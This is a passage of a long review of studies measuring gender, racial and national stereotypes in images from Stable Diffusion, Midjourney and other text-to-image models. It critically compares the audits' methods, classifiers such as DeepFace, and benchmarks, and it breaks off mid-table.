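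In another early test, described in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) used 50 pictures per occupation from version 1. Three online workers labelled each picture, and the majority's answer was kept. The share of women was within five percentage points of their share in the American workforce in only seven of 43 occupations. Yet the correlation between the two sets of shares was 0.87, so the order of occupations from most male to most female was much the same in the pictures as in the workforce.

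Naik and Nushi also found no Black people in the pictures for 37% of the occupations. Small samples explain some of this. If 5% of the people in a job are Black, a fair sample of 50 would contain none about once in 13 tries. If 12% are Black, which is close to the average across the professions that Luccioni and colleagues studied, this would happen about once in 600 tries. Chance alone therefore cannot explain why Black people were missing from more than a third of the occupations.

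The studies disagree about some individual jobs. Bianchi and colleagues found that the pilots in generated images were more male than the actual workforce, while Naik and Nushi found that women were overrepresented among them. Results for any single occupation are therefore a poor basis for a claim about the model, but the studies found an overall shortage of women whether they used captions, clusters or human labels.

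### Traits and crime-related words

Images of people with a given trait usually can't be compared with a workforce, as images of occupations can. Bianchi and colleagues put ten descriptions into the same sentence they had used for occupations and generated 100 faces for each. "An attractive person" produced faces with pale skin, blue eyes or long straight hair. "An emotional person" and "a seductive person" produced faces of white women, and "a person cleaning" produced only faces that looked like women's. The faces for "a poor person", "a thug" and "a person stealing" had dark skin and features that Americans stereotypically associate with Black people. "A terrorist" produced faces of brown men with dark hair and beards, and "an illegal person" produced brown faces.

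Bianchi and colleagues published no percentages for these ten descriptions. They show and discuss a random sample of ten pictures for each, because they argue that vivid examples alert people to a danger better than base rates do. Random selection guards against cherry-picking, and the patterns are easy to see. But a reader can't tell from ten pictures whether 70% or 100% of the "thugs" had dark skin, which matters to anyone checking whether a later version has improved.

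For Bloomberg's three crime-related words, according to *Stable Biases*, more than 80% of the "inmates" and more than half of the "drug dealers" fell into the three darkest of the six skin tones. Many of the "terrorists" had beards and head coverings. "Inmate" is one of the few words in this group with an official statistic, and Wan and colleagues compare the 80% with the share of people of colour in American prisons, which they put at less than half. Bloomberg's reporters had warned against this kind of comparison, because skin tone describes shade and prison statistics record race. A light-skinned Black prisoner would count as a person of colour in the prison statistics but not among the darker skin tones, and the reverse might be true of a tanned white prisoner. The gap is wide enough that it is probably real, but nobody can measure it from these figures.

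There isn't even a doubtful statistic for a word like "thug" or "attractive", so the results can only be compared with equal shares for each group or with the training images. Bianchi and colleagues argue that some of these requests are harmful whatever images result. Poor people don't share a particular face, so a model asked to draw one can only rely on associations. On this view, the fault lies partly in accepting the prompt, and adjusting the shares would not fix it. Someone illustrating an article about poverty would find this too strict, since photographers and painters have always had to choose a subject too. But the model repeated nearly the same choice a hundred times, whereas a photographer makes one choice at a time.

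The wording also affects whether a trait prompt produces a person at all. Naik and Nushi planned to test personality traits on Stable Diffusion with a sentence that did not mention a face. For certain traits, more than half of the pictures contained no human, and the researchers dropped Stable Diffusion from that part of their study.

### Doors, kitchens and cars

Stereotypes about places can appear in pictures without people. Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 pictures of each household object from a plain prompt, such as "a photo of a front door", and then from the same prompt with "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa" added. They averaged the CLIP vectors of each continent's pictures and checked which average each plain picture was closest to. The North American average was closest for 99% of front doors, 96% of kitchens, 99% of armchairs and every backyard.

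This result is less decisive than the percentages make it seem. There were only three continents to choose from, so a door that looked German had no European average to match. The averages also came from generated pictures, not photographs. The pictures for Africa showed signs of poverty, so an ordinary front door in a Nairobi suburb might well have been closer to the North American average than to the African one. The test does show that version 1.4 produced almost the same pictures for "a front door" and "a front door in North America", while adding "in Africa" changed them a great deal.

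Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, avoided both problems by asking 540 online workers in 27 countries to rate generated pictures of ten common things, including houses, kitchens, roads and weddings. Participants rated how well each picture reflected the same thing in their own surroundings, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used trick questions, such as a question about apples with a picture of a mango, to exclude people who weren't paying attention.

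When the prompt named no country, Americans gave Stable Diffusion's pictures the highest average rating, 3.46. Indians came second with 3.03, and every other country's average was below 3. Japan, South Korea and Greece had the lowest averages, all just under 2. Across both models in the study, ratings did not correlate with a country's wealth (−0.03) but correlated fairly strongly with its population (0.64). The default pictures therefore looked American rather than typical of rich Western countries, since Germans and Belgians recognised their surroundings less than Indians did. South Africa was the only African country with enough participants, so the study provides little evidence about the places where Bianchi and colleagues found the worst stereotypes.

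India's second place is also surprising because Naik and Nushi found that India was among the countries farthest from Stable Diffusion's default when they compared pictures of everyday scenes generated with and without a country in the prompt. The two results are consistent if the model's pictures of "India" were unlike what Indian participants see around them. The distance between two such sets of pictures can be large because the default pictures don't resemble the country, because the pictures generated with its name are caricatures, or both.

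Naming the country helped only partly, raising Stable Diffusion's average rating by 0.75 points, from 2.44 to 3.19. DALL-E 2's average rating rose by 1.44 points.

The best-known examples of national caricature are pictures of cars. Bianchi and colleagues got a shiny new car from the prompt "a photo of an American man with his car". When they replaced "American" with "Ethiopian" or "Iraqi", the car was broken or in bad condition, although the prompt didn't specify its condition. Pictures of "an Ethiopian man" often showed someone who looked malnourished, and pictures of "an Iraqi man" could include soldiers and weapons. Bianchi and colleagues print two random pictures for each prompt and give no counts, so this part of their study illustrates the stereotypes more than it measures how common they are.

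*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports the same pattern with cars for another country, India, and compares the generated pictures with real photographs. The generated Indian cars tended to be old and dilapidated, while the photographs showed much more variety. The difference was smaller for the United States. This comparison helps answer a possible objection to Bianchi and colleagues, that cars in poorer countries are in fact older on average. That would explain more old cars in the pictures, but not the disappearance of new ones.

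Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, extended the test to 135 nationalities, again with version 1.4. They started from an existing list of stereotypes that people hold about nationalities and kept the attributes that all their annotators agreed could appear in a picture. "Sombrero" stayed and "intelligent" went, which left 385 of 1,994. They generated 15 pictures per nationality from three plain prompts and asked people to tick which attributes they could see. Each person chose from a mixture of attributes stereotypical for that nationality and an equal number of random ones. The score for a nationality is

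θ = L(stereotypical) / L(random)

where L is how often, on average, the annotators ticked an attribute of that kind. The average came out at about three. "Poor" applied to half of the showings for Bangladeshis. Nigerians had a score of 27, and for Swedes and Togolese the ratio had no finite value because nobody ticked a single random attribute.

The scores compare the listed attributes with random ones, not with how people in each country actually look or live, so a score of three does not mean that the pictures were three times as stereotypical as reality. Some of the listed attributes are plain descriptions, such as "brown" for Indians, and real photographs would also score above one on those. The individual scores are also unreliable because there were only 15 pictures per country. The offensive attributes are more informative, since they were concentrated in pictures of people from Africa,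 South America and Southeast Asia.

People from the countries concerned have noticed the same things. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) studied how users react to Stable Diffusion's pictures of their own nationality and gender. One Egyptian woman complained that "Egypt is a lot more than sands, pyramids and sphinxes". Her objection was that the model offered hardly anything else, though a single picture of an Egyptian in front of a pyramid would be harmless. Participants also objected that the people looked too alike.

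### Asking for the opposite

Bianchi and colleagues found that more specific prompts often failed to remove stereotypes from the images. The prompt "a poor person" had produced dark-skinned faces. When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had dark skin, with blue eyes or another feature associated with whiteness added. "A white terrorist" still produced many men with long beards. When they asked for an African man with his "fancy house" or his "mansion", the picture showed a simple hut or a damaged building. "A wealthy African man and his house" produced a man in a suit, but the house did not change.

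Photographs that the model could have learned from do exist. Bianchi and colleagues typed "African man and his mansion" into Google's image search and found a man in opulent African dress in front of an ornate house. They concluded that the model is fundamentally unable to separate poverty from Blackness, whatever the prompt. That conclusion is too strong for evidence from a few prompts on one version at default settings. Their own results include a partial counterexample. Adding "from diverse cultures" produced more varied software developers and flight attendants, though it did nothing for "exotic" or "terrorist".

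Naik and Nushi counted such failures for occupations, using automatic classifiers on 250 pictures per prompt.

| Prompt | Pictures that showed the other gender |
|---|---|
| Male administrative assistant | 60% |
| Male receptionist | 53% |
| Male housekeeper | 25% |
| Female police officer | 24% |
| Female roofer | 19% |
| Male paralegal | 18% |
| Female cook | 10% |

A classifier that mistakes long-haired men for women would inflate these numbers, but it would have to misclassify most of the receptionists to explain the table. These are also the worst cases that Naik and Nushi chose to report, and they say that more specific prompts generally make the pictures more diverse. A user in 2023 could therefore usually get a woman engineer by asking for one. Specific prompts failed when they contradicted a strong association, which is when users would most need them to work.

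### Who "a person" looks like

In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a front-facing photo of a person", then repeated the request specifying a gender, a continent, one of 27 countries, or both a gender and a place. They generated 50 images for each of the 136 prompts. They used random seeds, as the free web version does, and did not rerun any prompt. Caliskan also worked on the study by Bianchi and colleagues, so the two studies are not wholly independent.

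The researchers tested whether pictures of "a person" looked more like those of "a man" or "a woman" without labelling anyone in them. For each pair of prompts, they compared each of the 50 pictures for one with each of the 50 for the other, using the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors, and averaged the 2,500 results. They also compared the sets by eye and found that their judgements agreed well with the scores. Sets scoring above about 0.63 looked very similar to them, and sets scoring below 0.41 looked dissimilar.

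| Compared with "a person" | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A man | 0.64 |
| A woman | 0.59 |
| A person of nonbinary gender | 0.41 |
| A person from Europe | 0.71 |
| A person from North America | 0.68 |
| A person from the USA | 0.77 |
| A person from Australia | 0.74 |
| A person from Ethiopia | 0.34 |
| A person from Papua New Guinea | 0.31 |

Africa as a whole scored 0.41 in the detailed results and 0.43 in the paper's abstract. The default for a continent also matched some of its countries better than others. "A person from Oceania" scored 0.77 with Australia and 0.74 with New Zealand, but 0.31 with Papua New Guinea.

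These scores are not shares, and 0.64 does not mean that 64% of the people were men. The average has a property that makes the gender result weaker than the title of the paper implies. If every vector is scaled to length 1, the average over all pairs equals the product of the two sets' mean vectors:

(1/2500) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · wⱼ = ū · w̄

A more varied set of pictures has a shorter mean vector, which lowers its score with everything else. If the pictures of women merely varied more in hair and clothing than those of men, "a woman" would score lower even if the pictures of "a person" showed equal numbers of men and women. That alone could produce a gap of 0.05. For Bangladesh, Mexico and Egypt, "a person" scored higher with "a woman" than with "a man".

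The same objection doesn't weaken the result for nationality. Ghosh and Caliskan report that the pictures of people from Papua New Guinea and Ethiopia varied far less than those of Americans. Low variety should push a score up, yet these two countries had the lowest scores. The gap is also many times larger than the one for gender, and the pictures visibly show light-skinned faces for "a person" and dark-skinned ones for the lowest-scoring countries. So there is good evidence that version 2.1 depicted a person as a light-skinned Westerner by default, but only fairly weak evidence that the default was a man.

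Naik and Nushi's results also conflict with the title's "man". They gave version 1 the prompt "a photo of a person" and had people label the first 50 pictures. The labels were 66% women and 28% men. With so few pictures, the true share of women could be anywhere from about 52% to 78%, which is still a majority. The two studies agree on race, since at least 70% of the people that Naik and Nushi's workers labelled were white.

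## Why audits disagree: versions, wording and classifiers

The studies that disagree about how Stable Diffusion depicts "a person" used different versions of the model, different prompts and different ways of labelling faces, any of which can change the result. Some researchers have run the same test on several versions, which removes some of these differences, but their results also conflict with other audits. The sharpest conflict is over whether the model depicts jobs held mostly by women as men's jobs, and it probably comes from the software used to label the pictures.

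### From version 1.5 to version 3

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four official releases. For each release, they generated 20 pictures for every combination of 20 occupations and five prompt wordings, 8,000 pictures in total. Ten of the occupations, such as engineer and pilot, have historically been men's jobs, and the other ten, such as nurse and librarian, have been women's jobs. They used DeepFace, a free program that estimates gender and race from a face, to label each picture as a man or a woman.

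| Version | Men in the pictures | Average distance from an even split | Women's shortfall against the US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium shows fewer men than 1.5. Its pictures are closer to the actual workforce but no closer to an even split between men and women, so whether it improved depends on which comparison is used. Nearly all of the change since XL was in the ten women's jobs, where the share of men fell from 65.5% to 45.2%. In the ten men's jobs, the published totals imply that it fell only from about 96% to 95%, and the share of men among pilots was higher than in any earlier version.

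Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, also found that XL was more skewed than 1.5. They generated 50 pictures for each of ten occupations, used two classifiers to label gender, and had two people check the pictures on which the classifiers disagreed. Eight of the ten occupations showed a single gender in XL, compared with two in 1.5. That count exaggerates the change, because four more occupations in 1.5 were 98% one gender, with one exception in about 50 pictures. The majority gender's average share rose from 91.7% to 99.0%. About 60% of that rise came from cooks, who went from 55% men to 100%.

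For race, the average skew that Wu and colleagues measured barely changed between versions, but the races shown for particular prompts did. "Illegal person" produced mostly Latino faces in 1.5, mostly Black faces in 2.1 and mostly Asian faces in XL. The Asian share for "poor person" rose from 25.5% to 70.5%. Wu and colleagues suspect that Stability AI added stereotyped pictures of Asian people to XL's training data, but the company has not disclosed that data. The researchers also found one improvement. When they asked for an African and "his fancy house", XL could show a well-dressed man and a handsome house, while the two older versions still produced signs of poverty. XL failed too when they replaced "African" with "Ethiopian".

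In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025), Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan measured skin colour directly instead of assigning people to races. They wrote prompts for 93 stigmatised identities, including illnesses, disabilities, religions and ethnic groups, and generated 50 pictures of each with versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL. A program found the skin in each picture and computed its lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Average lightness fell from 66.5 in version 1.5 to 57.5 in XL. Skin tones also became more uniform, with the typical colour difference between a picture and the average for its prompt dropping from 8.2 to 4.6. People have trouble seeing differences below about 5.

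Wilson and colleagues conclude that XL links stigma more strongly with dark skin, but their comparison prompt, which mentions no stigma, weakens that conclusion. Its pictures darkened almost as much, with lightness falling from 66.8 to 58.3, and became less varied in much the same way, so most of the average change affected everyone the model drew. The results for particular groups are better evidence, because lightness fell from 62.2 to 48.9 for the seven ethnic identities and from 61.2 to 38.1 for people described as working class or poor, far more than in the comparison pictures.

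A much larger comparison, *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), measured a kind of bias unrelated to gender or race. It tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024, asking each for 100 random objects and checking whether it added things nobody had requested, left out the object, or kept adding the same few extras. A model asked for an apple, for example, scores worse if it also draws a tree. Vice and colleagues concluded that general-purpose models were becoming less biased in this sense, which is not evidence that they stereotype less by gender or race. Stable Diffusion XL scored worse than versions 1.4, 2.1 and 3.5 even on this measure, and it was left out of the general-purpose trend because Vice and colleagues classed it as a photo-realism model.

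### Are there men among the nurses?

Gupta and Brown report that 57.6% of the people in the ten women's jobs were men. Bianchi and colleagues had found only women among the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants that version 1.4 generated.

The choice of jobs explains some of the gap. Gupta and Brown tested nurses but not housekeepers or flight attendants. They also counted "cleaner" as a women's job, although women make up 46% of cleaners in the workforce figure they used. About 87% of the cleaner pictures showed men, and without them the 57.6% falls to about 54%. But the results for nurses still conflict. Gupta and Brown report that 35% to 42% of the nurses were men, depending on the version. Wu and colleagues found no men among the nurses from 1.5, 2.1 or XL, three of the same four versions.

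Wording could matter, since Bianchi and colleagues requested a face and three of Gupta and Brown's five prompts specify a person at work. Wu and colleagues report their own prompt both as "a photo of the face of" someone and as "a photo of" someone. The shorter form is nearly identical to Gupta and Brown's first wording. If that first wording and their "headshot" wording had produced no male nurses in version 1.5, the three workplace wordings would have had to produce 35 men in 60 pictures, or 58%. That split would give a standard deviation between wordings of roughly 30 points, three times the average that Gupta and Brown report for version 1.5. Their average is also partly noise. With 20 pictures per wording, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points where men and women are equally common, and about 5 where 95% are men.

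Picture size is an unlikely cause of the disagreement. Gupta and Brown made every picture 512 pixels wide, although XL and 3 Medium are meant for larger ones (Wilson and colleagues give XL's default as 1,024). The small size may have spoiled some faces and distorted the comparison between versions. But 512 pixels is the normal size for version 1.5, and DeepFace already labelled 35% of that version's nurses as men.

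Audits can also disagree because they use different classifiers. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium to generate front-facing photos of Asian, Black and white women and men, 200 of each. They cropped the images to the face and checked whether three classifiers recognised the gender named in the prompt.

| Classifier | Women right, 2.1 | Men right, 2.1 | Women right, 3.5 Medium | Men right, 3.5 Medium |
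|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 51.1% | 99.6% | 76.5% | 100% |
| InsightFace | 80.9% | 87.5% | 83.0% | 89.8% |
| FairFace | 96.8% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

DeepFace labelled almost half of the women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 as men. FairFace labelled nearly all of the same faces as women, so the image model had responded to the word "woman" in the prompt. DeepFace's accuracy fell to 32.5% for Black women and 11.3% for women whom the prompt described as unhappy.

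At that error rate, DeepFace would report 49% men in a set of nurses who were all women. Gupta and Brown report 41% for version 2.1, so their result is compatible with the all-female nurses that Wu and colleagues found. The same reasoning works for a mixed group. If w is the true share of women, DeepFace will label

w × 0.511 + (1 − w) × 0.004

of the pictures as women. Gupta and Brown's averages imply that it did so for about 41% of version 2.1's pictures of women's jobs. Solving for w gives 80%, almost exactly the average share of women in those ten jobs in the American workforce. This correction is rough, because the error rates come from plain portraits and vary with race and expression, but it is large enough to remove the male majority.

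It also casts doubt on the apparent improvement in 3 Medium. DeepFace recognised women better in 3.5 Medium's pictures than in 2.1's, so some of the measured drop in men may reflect clearer faces rather than fewer men. Doh and colleagues did not test 3 Medium, but if DeepFace's error rates for 3.5 Medium also hold for it, women made up about 39% of all its pictures, compared with 44% of 2.1's, and the newer version would show a larger share of men.

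Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large error in one direction could explain their findings, but Doh and colleagues measured an error of about that size in that direction. In Gupta and Brown's study, one author checked 50 random pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48. If DeepFace had mislabelled half of the women, the check should have found about ten mistakes, so DeepFace's error rate in this study was probably lower. But 48 out of 50 is compatible with errors in as many as 14% of all pictures. If those errors were all women in women's jobs mislabelled as men, the share of men in those jobs would fall from 57.6% to about 30%. A sample of 50 would also contain only two or three nurses.

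Gupta and Brown also ran DeepFace without enforcing face detection, so it returns "man" or "woman" even when it finds no face. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), two annotators labelled 6,000 pictures from XL, 3 Medium and a fine-tuned variant called Dreamlike Photoreal. They could not tell the person's gender in about one picture in eight, because it showed several people, nobody, or somebody's back. DeepFace, run this way, might still label such pictures "man" or "woman", and prompts for people at work may well produce more of them than prompts for faces.

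Audits in which people examined the images themselves support the explanation that DeepFace missed many women. Bloomberg's reporters found that women made up an even larger share of generated social workers than of real ones, 82% of whom are women according to Gupta and Brown. But Gupta and Brown report that women were fewer than 30% of the social workers generated by version 1.5, which Lyu and colleagues say is the version Bloomberg used.

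Lyu and colleagues also scored the gender imbalance in each prompt's images, from 0 for equal numbers of men and women to 1 for a single gender. Occupations averaged 0.907 in Stable Diffusion XL and 0.861 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown's figures convert to 0.65 and 0.58 on the same scale. A classifier that mislabels half the women in an all-female job as men would lower the score in this way, although the two studies also used different lists of jobs.

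The male majority in women's jobs is therefore probably an artefact, but the models do tilt towards men overall. Across their 100 prompts and three models, Lyu and colleagues' annotators saw men in 63.6% of the pictures and women in 24.2%. They also found XL more skewed than 3 Medium (0.752 against 0.730 over all prompts). The difference is tiny, but it gives some support to that step in Gupta and Brown's trend.

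### Classifiers that undercount women

Classifiers commonly mislabel women more often than men, and DeepFace is an extreme case. Lyu and colleagues found this fault in all seven classifiers they compared with their human labels. FairFace, one of the better ones, mislabelled 11.7% of the women and 1.3% of the men. Automated audits are therefore likely to overstate the share of men, by a little or a lot depending on the classifier.

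An overall accuracy figure that looks tolerable for an audit can hide errors that fall mostly on one gender. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), DeepFace identified gender correctly in 81.3% of 40,000 generated pictures, compared with 99.2% for FairFace. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) reports a similar score for DeepFace, 0.81, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) puts its accuracy at 92.7% for faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and the competing model FLUX.1. The results Doh and colleagues obtained for Stable Diffusion 2.1 average 75%, but nearly every mistake involved a woman, and a larger sample does not cancel out a one-sided error of that kind.

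CLIP raises a different concern, because Stable Diffusion 1 and XL also use it to encode prompts, XL alongside a second encoder. If CLIP has learned to associate hospital scrubs with women, an audit could count that association twice, because it could push the model towards drawing women for the prompt "nurse" and the classifier towards labelling an ambiguous face above scrubs as a woman's.

Lyu and colleagues did not directly test whether CLIP imposed stereotypes on the pictures, but their results suggest that this was not the main source of the skew they measured. CLIP agreed with people on 95% of the clear pictures and underestimated the gender skew of all three models by 4% to 9%, whereas a classifier that imposed stereotypes would be expected to overestimate it. The finding of all-female nurses does not depend on CLIP, because Wu and colleagues reached it with two other classifiers,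 FairFace and MiVOLO, and with human judges.

A more practical weakness is that CLIP labels every picture it receives, even one of an empty room. One variant tries to fix this by discarding every picture on which CLIP is less than 90% confident. In Lyu and colleagues' test, this variant discarded four-fifths of the clear pictures and overestimated Dreamlike Photoreal's skew by 27%. They got better results by first removing pictures with no clear face or with several people, then using CLIP to classify the rest. For each model, the measured skew came within about 1.2% of the figure from human labelling. But they designed this method after studying errors on the same 6,000 pictures, so it may do less well on new ones.

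Software has more trouble classifying race than gender. FairFace and DeepFace agreed on race in only 56% of Wu and colleagues' pictures, while FairFace and MiVOLO agreed on gender in 92%. Results for CLIP conflict. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that it struggled to classify race, while *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* reports about 95% accuracy. The second test used only four racial categories, which makes the task easier.

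### Which workforce, and which cleaner?

Some disagreements would remain even if every image were labelled correctly. Gupta and Brown, who like most of the earlier auditors used American labour statistics, explain that much depends on how a prompt is matched to an official job category. Those statistics separate janitors (about 29% women) from maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). The 46% benchmark for "cleaner" is a weighted average of the two. "Scientist" covers both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%). "Babysitter" has no category, so Gupta and Brown used childcare workers.

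These choices rarely reverse a result, but they can greatly change its size. For example, women made up 8% to 20% of the generated cleaners, which is at least 9 points below their share of real janitors and at least 69 points below their share of real maids.

Wu and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues measured distance from an even split instead of using workforce statistics, which penalises models for accuracy. A model that exactly matched the American workforce in Gupta and Brown's 20 occupations would average 31.0 points from an even split, because most of those jobs are lopsided. Version 1.5 averaged 28.9, so by this standard it was less stereotyped than the workforce, even though it showed far too few women.

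Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, found that some researchers use equal picture quality for every group as their standard, rather than equal shares or real-world proportions. Whatever the standard, most researchers measure how far a model is from it without saying how far is acceptable, so two teams can get the same measurements and disagree about whether the model passed.

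The margin of error on 100 pictures is about ten points, so 16 of Gupta and Brown's 80 combinations of job and version were too close to an even split to call. They give a margin of only 1.8 points for each version overall, but that is probably too small, because they reused the same 20 seeds for every prompt and the pictures are therefore not fully independent. The margin also ignores the choice of jobs. If the result for one of the 20 jobs changed by 40 points, the version's average would move by 2 points, half the difference between 1.5 and XL.

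### A different benchmark for every prompt

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, tried to fix several of these problems. They borrowed an idea from American discrimination law, where courts accept names, neighbourhoods and occupations as indirect evidence about race. Their prompts specify a person's job, surname or where they come from, but never their race. They compared the images from each prompt with the matching US census data. For "a person from Baltimore", for example, they used the population of Baltimore.

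They used 50 jobs, 50 places and 50 surnames, with 100 pictures for each. Every prompt also asked for exactly one person facing the camera in the style of an identity photo, which should prevent most of the unreadable pictures that troubled earlier audits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the faces into white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other. Mucher and colleagues measured the mismatch with the census by the total variation distance,

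TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P(x) is a group's share of the pictures and Q(x) its share in the census. If a town is 60% white and 40% Black but the pictures are 90% white and 10% Black, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, meaning that 30% of the pictures would have to change group to match the town. Chance keeps the distance above zero even for a faithful model. With 100 pictures and a typical American mix, it would be about 0.06.

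| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | Flux Schnell (Black Forest Labs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.412 | 0.325 | 0.299 |
| Occupations | 0.420 | 0.313 | 0.330 |
| Surnames | 0.523 | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| All | 0.452 | 0.312 | 0.310 |

Stable Diffusion was the furthest from the census in every category. It showed too few white, Black and Hispanic people and too many Asian people in jobs such as chief executive and actor, but too few Asian people among nail technicians. Using an American benchmark for occupations is open to some objection, since a worldwide one would include far more Asians. That objection does not apply to place names such as Baltimore, whose residents live in the United States, and Stable Diffusion also did worst in that category. Mucher and colleagues chose fast, cheap versions of all three models, so the slower version of Stable Diffusion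 3.5 Large might behave differently.

The method still depends on a classifier, Gemini. In a check of 300 pictures, Gemini's labels matched those of two researchers almost as well as the researchers' labels matched each other, except on Hispanic faces. Gemini labelled some faces as Hispanic that the researchers saw as white, so Stable Diffusion's shortage of Hispanic people is probably larger than measured, and its shortage of white people is probably smaller. Appearance is also an especially poor guide to whether people describe themselves as Hispanic, because Hispanic people can have any skin colour.

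Mucher and colleagues do not assume that a model should match the census. They also measured skin tone separately, and the ranking changed. Stable Diffusion, the model furthest from the census, produced the widest range of the three.

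## Midjourney and other closed services compared

Researchers have tested Midjourney for stereotypes much less often than Stable Diffusion. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) looked at five earlier studies of bias, all of which had tested Stable Diffusion and only one of which had tested Midjourney. The best-documented tests of Midjourney used versions between V3 and V6.1, so they are weak evidence about the current V8.2.

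### Character traits in V3

*A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) compared Midjourney V3 with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, using pictures made in October 2022. The researchers took 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as powerful and powerless, from a psychological model of stereotypes. They used the prompt "portrait of a [adjective] person" to make 12 pictures per system for each of the 32 adjectives. The three researchers then judged each person's gender, skin colour and age by eye and averaged their judgements.

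In all three systems, "poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men, and in Midjourney it was the only adjective that did so strongly. Midjourney produced more men for words such as "high-status" and "dishonest", and more women for "powerless", "friendly" and "likable". It gave "modern" and "science-oriented" people lighter skin than "traditional" and "religious" ones. Some patterns in the other two systems contradicted the North American surveys that Fraser and colleagues had based their predictions on. For example, Stable Diffusion gave "dishonest" and "threatening" people lighter skin than "sincere" and "benevolent" ones.

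With only 12 pictures, chance can move a share near 50% by about 28 percentage points either way, so the result for any one adjective in one system is weak evidence. Fraser and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The result for "poor" is more reliable because it appeared in three systems, and because Bianchi and colleagues also got dark-skinned faces when they generated 100 pictures of "a poor person" with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

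The three systems also received slightly different prompts. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion tended to return paintings or black-and-white pictures, so Fraser and colleagues added "Kodak Portra 400", the name of a colour film, to the prompts for those two. This may have shifted their images towards the kind of people photographed on that film.

### Nationality, age and gender

The news outlet Rest of World used larger samples for Victoria Turk's October 2023 article, *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*. Its reporters asked Midjourney for a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food from each of six countries: China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States. They generated 100 pictures for each combination, 3,000 in all. The article does not name the version, but they probably used V5.2, which was the newest from June to December 2023.

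| Prompt | Count out of 100 pictures |
|---|---|
| An Indian person | 99 men; 92 people in a turban or similar headwear |
| A Mexican person | 99 people in a sombrero or similar hat |
| An American person | 94 women and 5 men; 100 pictures with a US flag |
| A plate of American food | 84 plates with a US flag |

Naming a country in a prompt is partly a request for signs of that country, so the hats and flags could be defended as a clumsy but literal response, but the other patterns could not. Almost all the Indian people looked over 60, and being old or male does not make anyone more recognisably Indian. Most of the Nigerian houses looked run-down, although the prompt did not mention their condition.

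The prompts for women produced much younger people. Most of the women looked between 18 and 40, while the men from most countries looked over 60. The women also had lighter skin. For China, India, Indonesia and Mexico, the typical "woman" was at least two steps lighter on the six-step skin scale than the typical "person", who was usually a man.

Other tests found the same link between age and gender. In V3, some of the adjectives Fraser and colleagues tried produced mainly older men and others mainly younger women, but none produced mainly older women. According to Ferreira's *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (2025), *Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 all showed women as younger and happier than men. *AI-Generated Images for representing Individuals* (2025) describes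 an attempt to illustrate population data with Midjourney 5.2, which readily drew young, slim, light-skinned people, especially women. The words "octogenarian" and "nonagenarian" did not make people look old enough, so the designers had to add details such as white hair, a stoop and frailty. They give no counts, but their difficulty is hard to reconcile with the elderly men in Rest of World's pictures unless how old Midjourney made people look depended heavily on gender and nationality.

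Requests that went against a stereotype could fail in Midjourney, as they did in Stable Diffusion. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* describes a small study in *The Lancet* in which researchers tried to get a picture of a dark-skinned doctor treating a light-skinned child, but Midjourney returned colonial clichés. AlgorithmWatch then gave one prompt to Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and the Russian model Kandinsky, and concluded that some produced worse stereotypes than others but none did well on diversity.

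### V6.1 against its competitors

Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, gave 100 short prompts to Midjourney 6.1, DALL-E 3 and Stability AI Core, a model from the company behind Stable Diffusion. The prompts named 34 nationalities, 33 occupations and 33 adjectives. Each system made four pictures per prompt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, then answered a list of 9 to 12 yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether they reinforced a negative stereotype about clothing. The Social Stereotype Index is the share of questions answered with yes:

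SSI = (number of stereotypes found) / (number of questions)

| Prompts | Midjourney 6.1 | DALL-E 3 | Stability AI Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
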